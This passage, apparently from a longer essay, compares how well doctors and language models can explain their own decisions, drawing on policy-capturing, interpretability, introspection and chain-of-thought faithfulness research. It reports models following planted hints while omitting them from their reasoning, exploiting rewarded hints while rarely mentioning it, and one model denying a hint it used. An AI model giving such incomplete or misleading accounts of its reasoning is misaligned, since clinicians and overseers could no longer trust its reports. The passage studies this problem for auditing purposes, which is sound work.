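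An examiner is unlikely to mislead a doctor this way by accident, because the chart records the treatment. But doctors can be wrong about things the chart leaves out. When Jennett and colleagues compared interviews with charts, they found doctors describing "something having been done that really had not". An interviewer may reduce such mistakes by taking the doctor through the consultation before asking for reasons. Sinnott and colleagues did something like this in their own research on patients with several long-term illnesses, prompting family doctors to describe each patient's care in chronological order.

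### Comparing what doctors say with what they do

To check a doctor's account of a decision, we need another way to find out what influenced it. Psychologists do this with a method called policy capturing, or judgement analysis. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) used it to study how 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, in south-west England, prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs.

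The researchers first made up 130 patients, each with 13 characteristics, such as cholesterol level, age, diabetes, smoking and attitude to treatment. In real patients many of these go together, which makes it hard to tell which one a doctor is responding to. A computer therefore generated the values at random, so that the characteristics were barely correlated.

Each doctor then saw the patients one at a time on a screen and marked the likelihood of prescribing, from 0% to 100%. Suppose a doctor gives patients with diabetes an average of 60% and patients without it an average of 45%. Since the two groups are similar in other respects, the difference is probably due to the diabetes. Multiple regression makes this kind of comparison for all 13 characteristics at once, by finding the weights that best predict the doctor's answers:

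likelihood of prescribing = b₁ × cholesterol + b₂ × diabetes + … + b₁₃ × personality + error

The researchers calculated a separate set of weights for each doctor, all on a common scale. A weight of 0 means the characteristic made no difference, and a weight of 1 means it was the only one that did. A negative weight means it made the doctor less likely to prescribe.

Finally, they asked the doctors which characteristics had influenced them, in which direction, and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table compares the answers with the regression results for six characteristics. The regression covers the 33 doctors with usable data, and 34 doctors gave interviews.

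| Characteristic | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe | Doctors with a significant positive weight | Median rating by doctors (0–10) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Signs of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
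| Patient keen on treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |

The doctors were right about how cholesterol influenced their prescribing. However, 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but the regression confirmed this for only seven. They also rated family history slightly above the patient's attitude, although attitude had nearly three times as much influence on average.

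The count of seven probably exaggerates the doctors' mistake. With 130 patients, a weight would need to be about 0.10 to 0.15 to reach statistical significance, depending on how consistent the doctor was, so a doctor who gave family history a small but real weight would not be counted. The averages are a fairer comparison and still show a large discrepancy. On average, the doctors rated family history at 7 and cholesterol at 9, but family history had less than a sixth of cholesterol's influence.

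Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which factors were medically relevant but could not weigh so many at once. Social embarrassment doesn't seem to be the main explanation, since nineteen doctors said openly that they would be less likely to treat smokers, even though smoking adds to the risk of heart disease. Some asked why they should help people who were unwilling to help themselves.

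The doctors were also usually right when they said that a characteristic had not influenced them, but less reliable when they said that it had. An examiner still cannot assume that a doctor's denials are accurate, because the shoppers with the stockings were wrong when they denied that position had influenced them. The difference may be that the doctors were considering a list of medical facts that they had just read. They might not notice the influence of something that should not matter, such as the order in which they saw the patients.

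A follow-up study, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries and colleagues, 2000), recorded which pieces of information 30 family doctors selected while deciding whether to prescribe. The doctors' ratings of what had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had selected, but not of what had affected their decisions. They may have known what they had paid attention to and assumed it had mattered.

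This fits both sides of the older argument. The doctors could report what they had attended to, as Ericsson and Simon would predict, but they were much worse at saying what effect it had, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. In an earlier thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) rejected the explanations that doctors understood their own decisions but could not put that understanding into words, and that the mismatch was a by-product of the regression method. She found support for the ideas that doctors report what they were aware of and that they report how they think such decisions ought to be made.

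Policy capturing is limited as evidence about CSR because it measures a doctor's general tendencies over many imaginary patients, whereas a CSR examiner asks about one real patient. A doctor whose decisions rarely depend on family history might still have prescribed for Mrs Jones because her father and brother both died of heart attacks. The doctors in Plymouth also had to sum up 130 decisions in a single rating for each characteristic, and Ericsson and Simon expect people to answer such general questions badly.

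### What an examiner can learn from the answers

Questions about particular patients seem to reveal more about what moved a doctor. In the interviews that Sinnott and colleagues reviewed, doctors filled gaps in their charts and explained judgements that a chart would rarely record, such as how long they expected a patient to live or what they thought the patient wanted. The doctor had much of this information at the time, but the interviewer did not. A colleague reading the notes could not have guessed that a patient had demanded a particular drug, so these answers have a better chance of passing Nisbett and Wilson's test.

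Even so, a doctor who reports the demand accurately may be wrong about how much difference it made. Doctors can also fail to notice an influence at all. When Sinnott and colleagues interviewed family doctors about patients with several illnesses, they noticed that the doctors tended to leave existing prescriptions unchanged. They suggest that doctors may be unaware of this passivity, so an ordinary interview might not uncover it. An interview may also prompt thoughts that the doctor did not have when making the decision. In one study of what information doctors needed, it was unclear whether their uncertainties had affected the patients' care or had only occurred to them during the discussion.

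A clinician's answers are therefore strong evidence of what the clinician knows and can justify. They are reasonable evidence of what the clinician noticed, particularly if the interview happens soon after the case and the clinician volunteers it. They are weaker evidence that a particular finding caused the decision, and weaker still of how much that finding counted compared with others.

One reply is that an explanation also commits the doctor to acting in a certain way in future. Suppose a doctor tells an examiner that she sent a breathless man home because he had a fever and no swelling in his ankles. She has implied that swollen ankles would have made her hesitate. If she later sends home a similar patient with swollen ankles, her colleagues can ask her why, and she will have to find a relevant difference or admit a mistake. Knowing this, she may start checking ankles more carefully.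 Her explanation could then be a good guide to her future decisions even if it was wrong about the first one.

This is a good reason to ask doctors for their reasons, but the commitment won't necessarily change what they do. Most of the Plymouth doctors sincerely believed that family history should count in favour of treatment, but it made little difference to their decisions. Evans and colleagues warn that lectures and textbooks may make doctors more aware of a risk factor without changing what they prescribe. The same could be true of a doctor who states her reasons to an examiner, and neither of them would find out unless somebody looked at her later charts.

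## What a language model draws on when asked about an earlier decision

Unlike a doctor, a language model can't try to remember making an earlier decision, because answering a question doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Its developers set those during training. Some chatbots seem to remember past conversations because they save notes and add them to the text the model receives.

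When an examiner asks a model why it recommended antibiotics, the model computes a continuation of the text the software supplies, just as it did when it made the recommendation. That text now includes the examiner's question. The information available for the explanation depends on how much of the original text is still there and whether the same model is processing it.

### Three ways of asking

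The examiner could ask about the breathless man of 71, whom the model recommended sending home with antibiotics, by typing the question directly beneath the recommendation in the same conversation. The software then sends the model the letter, the notes, the recommendation and the question as one long text. For each fragment of this text, the model computes a large set of numbers called activations, which are its working state at that point. It can use the activations for earlier fragments as it writes later ones.

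The activations for a fragment depend only on that fragment and the text before it. The examiner's question comes last, so it can't change the activations for the letter and the notes. Apart from small rounding differences, those activations are the same ones that led to the recommendation. The model has an advantage over a doctor here, since nobody can restore a doctor's brain to its state before a decision. But the model may not use those earlier activations when it explains itself.

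The software may drop the reasoning trace from the conversation once the model has answered, and the model must then explain its conclusion without access to that trace. Some providers also hide the trace from users or show them only a summary, so the examiner cannot compare the full trace with the explanation.

The conversation also doesn't show how much chance affected the answer. A model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model had a 60% chance of recommending discharge and a 40% chance of recommending admission, and discharge came up, the conversation would record only the discharge recommendation. A confident explanation of why discharge was right would hide how easily the model could have recommended admission.

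Alternatively, the examiner could paste a transcript into a new session. If it matched the original text exactly, including the markers between speakers' turns, this would amount to continuing the old conversation. A pasted transcript is unlikely to be that complete, because hospital software may add standing instructions and retrieved guidelines and test results that a copy of the visible exchange leaves out. The model also receives the exchange as a document to comment on, so its activations will differ from the original ones, and the examiner can't tell by how much.

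The provider may also have replaced the model since the decision. The examiner would then be questioning a successor, which reads the earlier advice much as a new doctor reads a colleague's notes. The successor might still write "I recommended antibiotics because …", even though the earlier model made the recommendation.

The model has the least information about its earlier decision in a new session where the examiner supplies only the chart and the decision. This setup most resembles chart-stimulated recall, where a doctor can do well by remembering things that nobody wrote down. The model has no memory of the patient, so if the referral letter isn't in the file, it has no access to what the letter said, even if the decision depended on it. Its answer may still be a good justification, and an examiner could use it to test the model's knowledge of chest infections. But as an explanation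 of what caused the decision, the answer is little better than an informed guess.

### What a hospital would have to keep

Much of the difference between these situations comes from record-keeping. A hospital would need the records in the table to question a model about its advice under the best conditions.

| Record | What the examiner could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact input, including standing instructions and the order of the documents | What the model had to work with, and whether the referral letter was there at all |
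| Documents the software retrieved | Whether the model had an outdated or irrelevant guideline |
| Tool calls (requests the model sent to other programs) and their results | Whether a mistake began with the model or with, say, a dosage calculator |
| Model version | Whether the model now answering is the one that gave the advice |
| Settings, such as how much randomness the software allowed | How to repeat the case under the same conditions |
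| Reasoning trace, with a note if it is only a summary | Whether the later explanation agrees with the working |
| The answer as the clinician saw it | Whether the software shortened or changed it |

An ordinary chart contains almost none of this. A hospital would have to save these records when the model gave its advice, because nobody could reliably reconstruct them later. Surgeons taking the American orthopaedic board's examination, by contrast, can gather their files months after operating.

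Complete records are less useful if the provider has withdrawn the model. A hospital could avoid this by running a model whose weights it holds, or by making the provider promise access to old versions for as long as somebody might need to investigate.

### Two explanations checked against the computation

Even with perfect records, a model's explanation may not describe what it did. Checking this directly means looking inside the model, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did for a few short answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of Anthropic's from 2024. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5". They used the copy to identify features that might have led to an answer, then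 suppressed those features in the real model to see whether its answer changed.

When researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, it worked along two paths at once. One estimated the total as somewhere near 92. The other found the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got there, the model said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

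The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but it describes carrying a 1 where the model used a rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add by whatever method produced correct answers, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Nisbett and Wilson similarly described people as explaining their choices with theories they share with everyone else. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the explanation in the same conversation, straight after the answer, so it was partly wrong even under the most favourable of the three conditions.

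The result was better in a medical example. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy in which blood pressure rises, and that visual disturbances were a warning sign of a severe form.

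The model's features for the woman's pregnancy and symptoms had activated features for preeclampsia, although that word was not in the question. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a reasonable alternative, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became a loss of appetite, which would fit gallbladder disease.

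So the model's stated reason was a real step toward its answer, but it was less informative about how much each finding mattered. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then, more weakly, the other findings. The model's explanation referred only to the "presentation" as a whole, so an examiner would have learned the diagnosis behind the question but not which findings had led to it.

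This was also a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues found others harder to follow. In one, a 45-year-old man had worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. It gave a long rationale, which said that chest pain would raise suspicion of an acute heart problem. Features for heart failure had responded to his breathlessness and swollen ankles, as they should. But features for an acute blockage of the heart's blood supply also made the model more likely to ask about chest pain, and these received only weak input from any of his listed symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had weighed the two conditions against each other. A reader would find the rationale in this case at least as convincing as the one in the pregnant woman's.

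### Comparing a model with its twin

A few traced answers can't show whether models generally have introspective access. Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people explain themselves more accurately than an outsider could. Researchers can apply a stricter version of this test to language models, because they can choose an outsider almost identical to the model.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did this with 21 models whose weights are public. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature, which makes one of them ungrammatical. "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" would be such a pair. A model's preference between them follows from the probability it assigns to each:

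direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model in words which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model has introspective access, its replies should match its own direct preferences better than another model's. This comparison is weak evidence unless the two models are very similar, because any two models with different training will disagree to some extent. Song and colleagues therefore included twins, which are models that their developers had trained in the same way from different random starting points.

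The models were good at choosing the grammatical sentence by both methods. But their replies predicted their own direct preferences no better than one would expect from the similarity between models, and a model had no significant advantage over its twin. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on next-word prediction, also found no sign of introspective access.

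Judging grammar is very different from recommending treatment, and Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better. Still, the result shows how a model can give sensible answers about its own preferences without drawing on them. These models could answer from their extensive knowledge of English grammar, just as a model asked about its treatment advice could answer from its knowledge of medicine.

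Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported more encouraging results in *Looking Inward*. They trained each model to predict its own replies to hypothetical questions, and it did better than a different model trained on the same replies. Song and colleagues object that the models may have differed too much for a fair comparison. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would influence their answers, and their predictions tended to fail when the answers were long. An examiner would most want the advantage in these cases, because clinical advice is often long and the referral letter in the invented case acts as a hint.

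### Stating how much each consideration counted

Policy capturing showed that family doctors in Plymouth were poor judges of how much each fact about a patient influenced their prescribing. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked a similar question about two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Unlike the Plymouth researchers, they could give their subjects new preferences and know exactly what those preferences should be.

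They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two flats. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁ × attribute 1 + w₂ × attribute 2 + … + w₅ × attribute 5

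The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then had the models make new choices and calculated from these the weights the models were using. In separate sessions, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. For GPT-4o, the stated weights correlated with the calculated ones at 0.54. For the original GPT-4o, which hadn't seen the choices and could only guess, the correlation was 0.10.

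The researchers then trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new decision-makers, for whom the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what such a person would want. The table gives the correlations between stated and real weights.

| Preferences | Training in self-report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
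|---|---|---|---|
| Random, learned from examples | Before | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random, learned from examples | After | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's existing ones | Before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's existing ones | After | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so GPT-4o's stated weights accounted for about 29% of the variation in its real weights before the extra training and about 55% afterwards. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found for people is about 0.80, or about 64% of the variation, so the trained models came fairly close to the best human result.

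A model in a new session has no record of the earlier decision. If it is the same version, though, it has the weights that produced the decision, so it is not just an outsider and may be able to describe its general tendencies. That would be useful to an examiner who suspected a model of relying too heavily on referral letters.

It isn't clear that the models were introspecting, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that they were. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes without consulting anything when asked. Common sense could also explain the results for existing preferences, because a model's idea of what people want presumably resembles everyone else's. Like the Plymouth doctors, the models were also describing a policy, and a model that describes its policy well could still be wrong about why it sent one patient home.

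### Planting a thought and asking about it

A more direct test of introspective access is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on several Claude models. For example, he recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for the same request with other words in place of "dust". This left a pattern that represented dust. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

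Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best settings. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected something before mentioning the planted word, and then identified the word correctly. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted word, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. In one failed trial, Lindsey planted the word "ocean", and the model said it detected nothing, then remarked that the ocean was calm.

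Lindsey had also told the model that he might plant a thought. Without this warning, when he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the planted word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also uses a prompt that tells the model to expect a planted word in half of the trials. An examiner couldn't warn a model about an influence that nobody had suspected.

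Another of Lindsey's experiments was closer to an examiner's question about a past decision. He asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. But if he had planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activations before the answer, it was more likely to accept the word as intended. Planting it after the answer did not have this effect.

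The model's claim about what it had intended therefore depended partly on its state before it answered. This is some evidence that asking in the same conversation, or in an exact reconstruction of it, gives the model information that an ordinary transcript would not. But when the model accepted "bread" as intentional, it made up a reason for having thought of it, so a model could correctly report what it was going to say and still invent the reason.

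Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail. The two most capable models he tested did best, so newer ones may be more reliable, but capability didn't predict success among the others.

### What a model can put into words

These failures may arise partly because much of a model's internal activity is in a form it can't report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for activation patterns that, averaged over many texts, make the model more likely to produce a particular word later. They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The pattern for "soccer" was strongly active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped this pattern for the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

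Next, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part made up of these reportable patterns and a remainder. The reportable part typically accounted for 6–7% of the variation. Yet when they swapped one concept for another using only this part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, at the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials.

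A model can also use information without putting it in a form it can report. In one test, the model correctly used the past tense to continue a passage about past events, but the pattern for "past" never became prominent. When the researchers asked about the timing of the events beforehand, the pattern appeared as the model read the same passage.

A referral letter might influence a recommendation in the same way, without the model representing "the letter says infection" in a form it could report. If so, asking later in the same conversation could not change how the model had read the letter. The model could still look back at the letter and infer that it had probably mattered, but the examiner could make the same inference. Ericsson and Simon made a similar distinction between reporting and inferring in people.

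### Training a model to explain itself

Models may explain their decisions better if developers train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave a small public model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with a randomly chosen hint at the end, such as "Hint: B". They ran each question with and without the hint to see whether the hint changed the model's answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer had changed and what it would have been without the hint.

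The trained copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, got both right 58.1% of the time after being trained to make the same predictions about Qwen. Without training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for this to happen in about half. An examiner who relied on the untrained model's predictions would have missed most of the cases in which the hint affected its answer.

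Li and colleagues argue that Qwen did better than Llama because a model has privileged access to its own workings. Song and colleagues' objection applies here too, since Qwen resembles itself much more closely than Llama does. Another of Li and colleagues' results supports the objection. When they trained models to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, so a closely related model may describe those features as well as the model itself does.

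For a hospital, the accuracy of the explanations would matter more than whether they came from introspection. But a one-letter hint is a simple influence, and the researchers could check its effect automatically. Training a model to report the influence of referral letters would require many cases in which somebody had already measured that influence. Training also produces a modified copy of the model, so the model explaining the advice would not be quite the one that gave it. Li and colleagues say that such explanations must always be checked by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

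### What a hospital examiner can reach

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between explaining a model by its inner workings and explaining it by its predictions on particular tasks. Most research on introspection depends on the inner workings. To plant a concept or trace a sum, a researcher must be able to record and change a model's activations. Song and colleagues needed only the probabilities behind the model's words, but most commercial providers don't disclose those either. Plunkett and colleagues needed neither activations nor probabilities. They used OpenAI's service for training its models on customers' examples, but they needed thousands of choices to do it.

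A hospital examiner will more often have a chat window, the chart and whatever the supplier has logged. If the hospital ran a public model on its own computers, its staff could inspect the activations, but they would need specialists to interpret them, and even specialists don't always succeed. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying view of how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answer for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But an examiner with the exact input and the same model version could remove the referral letter from the file, run the model again and see whether it still recommended sending the man home.

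## Whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

In a re-run test, an examiner gives the model the same case again with one item changed, here by removing the letter, to see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do this properly with a doctor, who would recognise the patient, but an examiner can present the case to a model in new sessions as often as necessary.

The examiner can compare the results with the model's explanation. Researchers have done this in two ways. Some add a cue that sways the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Others remove or alter the findings that the explanation cites, then check whether the answer changes. Both kinds of experiment have pitfalls, which are easiest to see with a single patient.

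### One patient, sixty runs

In the invented case, the model recommended sending the breathless man home and gave his fever and crackles as its reasons. Suppose a hospital runs his original file 20 times and the model recommends discharge in 18 of them. The hospital then deletes the phrase "likely chest infection" from the referral letter, and the model recommends discharge in only 7 runs out of 20. Finally, the hospital restores the phrase and deletes the fever, and the model recommends discharge in 17 out of 20. (These numbers are invented too.)

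Deleting the phrase lowered the discharge rate from 0.90 to 0.35, a difference of 0.55. Deleting the fever lowered it by 0.05. Another 60 runs would give slightly different figures by chance, so the hospital also needs the standard error of each difference. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, this is:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

| File | Runs recommending discharge | Drop from original | Standard error | 95% range |
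|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | | | |
| Without "likely chest infection" | 7 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Without the fever | 17 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.25 |

The ranges are approximate, since the formula works better with more runs, but the phrase clearly had an effect. The fever may have had no effect, or it may have raised the discharge rate by as much as 25 percentage points. The hospital would need about 330 runs of each version to distinguish a five-point drop from chance.

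Judging by these results, the model's explanation poorly describes what caused its answer, even if it justifies the answer well. The explanation cites a finding that had no detectable effect on the answer and omits a phrase that had a large effect.

Running each version only once would be misleading. The model recommends discharge nine times in ten with the original file, so two runs of that file will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A run with the fever and a run without it will disagree 22% of the time. If the recommendation changed, the examiner would naturally attribute the change to the missing fever, although chance could explain most such changes. With one run of each version, the examiner would also miss the effect of the letter 38% of the time.

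The model may have used the fever even though deleting it had little effect, because the crackles were still in the file. If either finding is enough to suggest an infection, deleting one changes nothing, even if the model used both. The hospital could check this by deleting them together. It could do the same with the letter and the findings to distinguish between the four ways the recommendation might have come about.

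| What led to discharge | Delete the phrase | Delete fever and crackles | Delete all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The findings alone | Still discharge | Changes | Changes |
| The letter alone | Changes | Still discharge | Changes |
| Either was enough | Still discharge | Still discharge | Changes |
| The letter changed how the model read the findings | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Real results would be less tidy, since a deletion usually makes a recommendation more or less likely without settling it.

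The hospital must also decide what "deleting" the fever means. It could leave out the man's temperature or record a normal one, which would describe a different patient who is less likely to have an infection. It could also remove the letter's diagnosis or replace it with "likely heart failure". Removing information and replacing it test different things, and a model might respond to one but not the other.

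### Adding a cue and looking for it in the explanation

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the cue experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, their cues included a pattern in the positions of the sample answers and an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

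Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example inspired by this work. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills or age, but never sex. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned sex.

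Many newer models write much longer reasoning traces, which might leave more room for the real reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested two of them, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. It added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and looked at cases where the model had used the hint. Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For improper hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

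The traces that left out the hint were, on average, substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned it in less than 2% of their traces. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of four things raises the risk of cancer, and the hint is that the answer is fish. The model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

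Anthropic concedes that such tests are contrived, since exam questions don't normally come with hints. Patients' files do contain other people's opinions, though, and a sensible doctor gives them some weight. A model could reasonably rely partly on the referral letter, but an examiner might not be able to tell from its explanation how much it did.

### Why the percentages vary so much

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint, which happened in 10,276 runs with written hints. Young then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. It classified 69.7% as doing so, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

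For R1, the figure was 74.8%, almost double what Anthropic had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge may have applied a broader standard, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. A second scoring method, which first searched the traces for words connected with the hint, raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. For hints attributed to a professor, this method gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the judge. In a companion study of the same traces, the kappa for agreement between scoring methods on these hints was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance.

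The methods probably gave different results because they measured different things. A search for the word "professor" finds every trace that mentions one, but the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A clinical trace could likewise contain the words "the letter suggests infection" and then present the case for infection as though the letter had made no difference. An examiner would have to decide whether those words counted as an acknowledgement.

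The kind of hint also mattered, as Young's results from the judge show.

| What the hint told the model | Traces acknowledging its influence |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question included this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic marking system expected this answer | 77.7% |
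| Somebody had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The first two most resemble what a model would encounter in a hospital, where files contain colleagues' opinions and perhaps the model's own earlier advice. Models also acknowledged these two least.

These figures describe traces, which clinicians may never see. Young also counted words connected with the hint in both the traces and the answers shown to the user. They appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a public model from OpenAI, they appeared in 93% of traces and in none of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their replies. That is a strong claim, because he had asked the models to select a single option, and such a short answer leaves little room to mention the hint. But the gap would matter in a hospital whatever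 its cause, since a clinician who saw only the answers would usually find no sign of the hint.

The problem persists in newer models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (CoT stands for chain of thought), an online report of a replication with several of them, measures how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it and subtracts how often it gave the same answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some models have also denied seeing a hint that affected their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) quotes one such reply, "I don't see any hints in this question".

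### Whether leaving something out makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue experiments wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's answer comes from a huge number of calculations, so any explanation in ordinary language must leave most of them out. An explanation is false if it denies that a hint affected the answer when it did, but one that doesn't mention the hint may still be correct about everything it does mention.

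To test this, the researchers had three small models answer the same questions many times, and looked at the runs in which each model followed the hint. If a model left out the hint only because it was being selective, some of its explanations should mention it. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 explanations, while the other two had less than a 50% chance. When the hint was hidden in data about the question or conveyed by black squares next to an answer, generating more explanations made little difference.

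The 90% figure could arise even if most explanations left out the professor. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). At that rate, a clinician who read one explanation, as is normal, would usually see no mention of the professor. An examiner with more time could generate several explanations and look for influences that appear in only some of them.

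Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a trace without the hint need not be an excuse made up after the model has reached its answer. When they replaced such traces with three dots, over 20% of the answers changed in many of their tests, so the traces had helped produce some of the answers. In the invented case, the letter might lead the model to write that the crackles suggest infection, and that sentence might then lead it to recommend antibiotics. The trace would correctly show a step towards the recommendation but omit the letter that prompted it. To find out whether the letter had affected the recommendation, an examiner would still need to run the case without it.

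### Removing the findings that a model cites

The cue experiments only show whether a model mentions the influence the researchers planted. Matton and colleagues tried to measure the influence of everything in the question. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions describing patients from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. They used GPT-4o to list the pieces of information in each question, such as the patient's vital signs, and to rewrite the question leaving out one piece at a time. They collected 50 responses to every version.

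For each piece of information, they calculated how far removing it shifted the model's answers. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the proportions of the answers stay the same and grows as they move apart:

effect = Σ (new share of each answer) × ln(new share / original share)

For the invented patient, with answers grouped into discharge and everything else, this effect is about 0.89 for the letter's phrase and 0.01 for the fever. Matton and colleagues improved such estimates by pooling information from similar questions. They also counted how often the model's explanations implied that each item had mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these counts, so a model scores well if its explanations most often mention the items that most affect its answers.

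On the medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. All three scored higher on questions about social stereotypes (0.75, 0.56 and 0.62, respectively). But 30 questions give only rough estimates. The 90% range for Claude's medical score, for instance, runs from 0.01 to 0.59, so the order of the models is uncertain.

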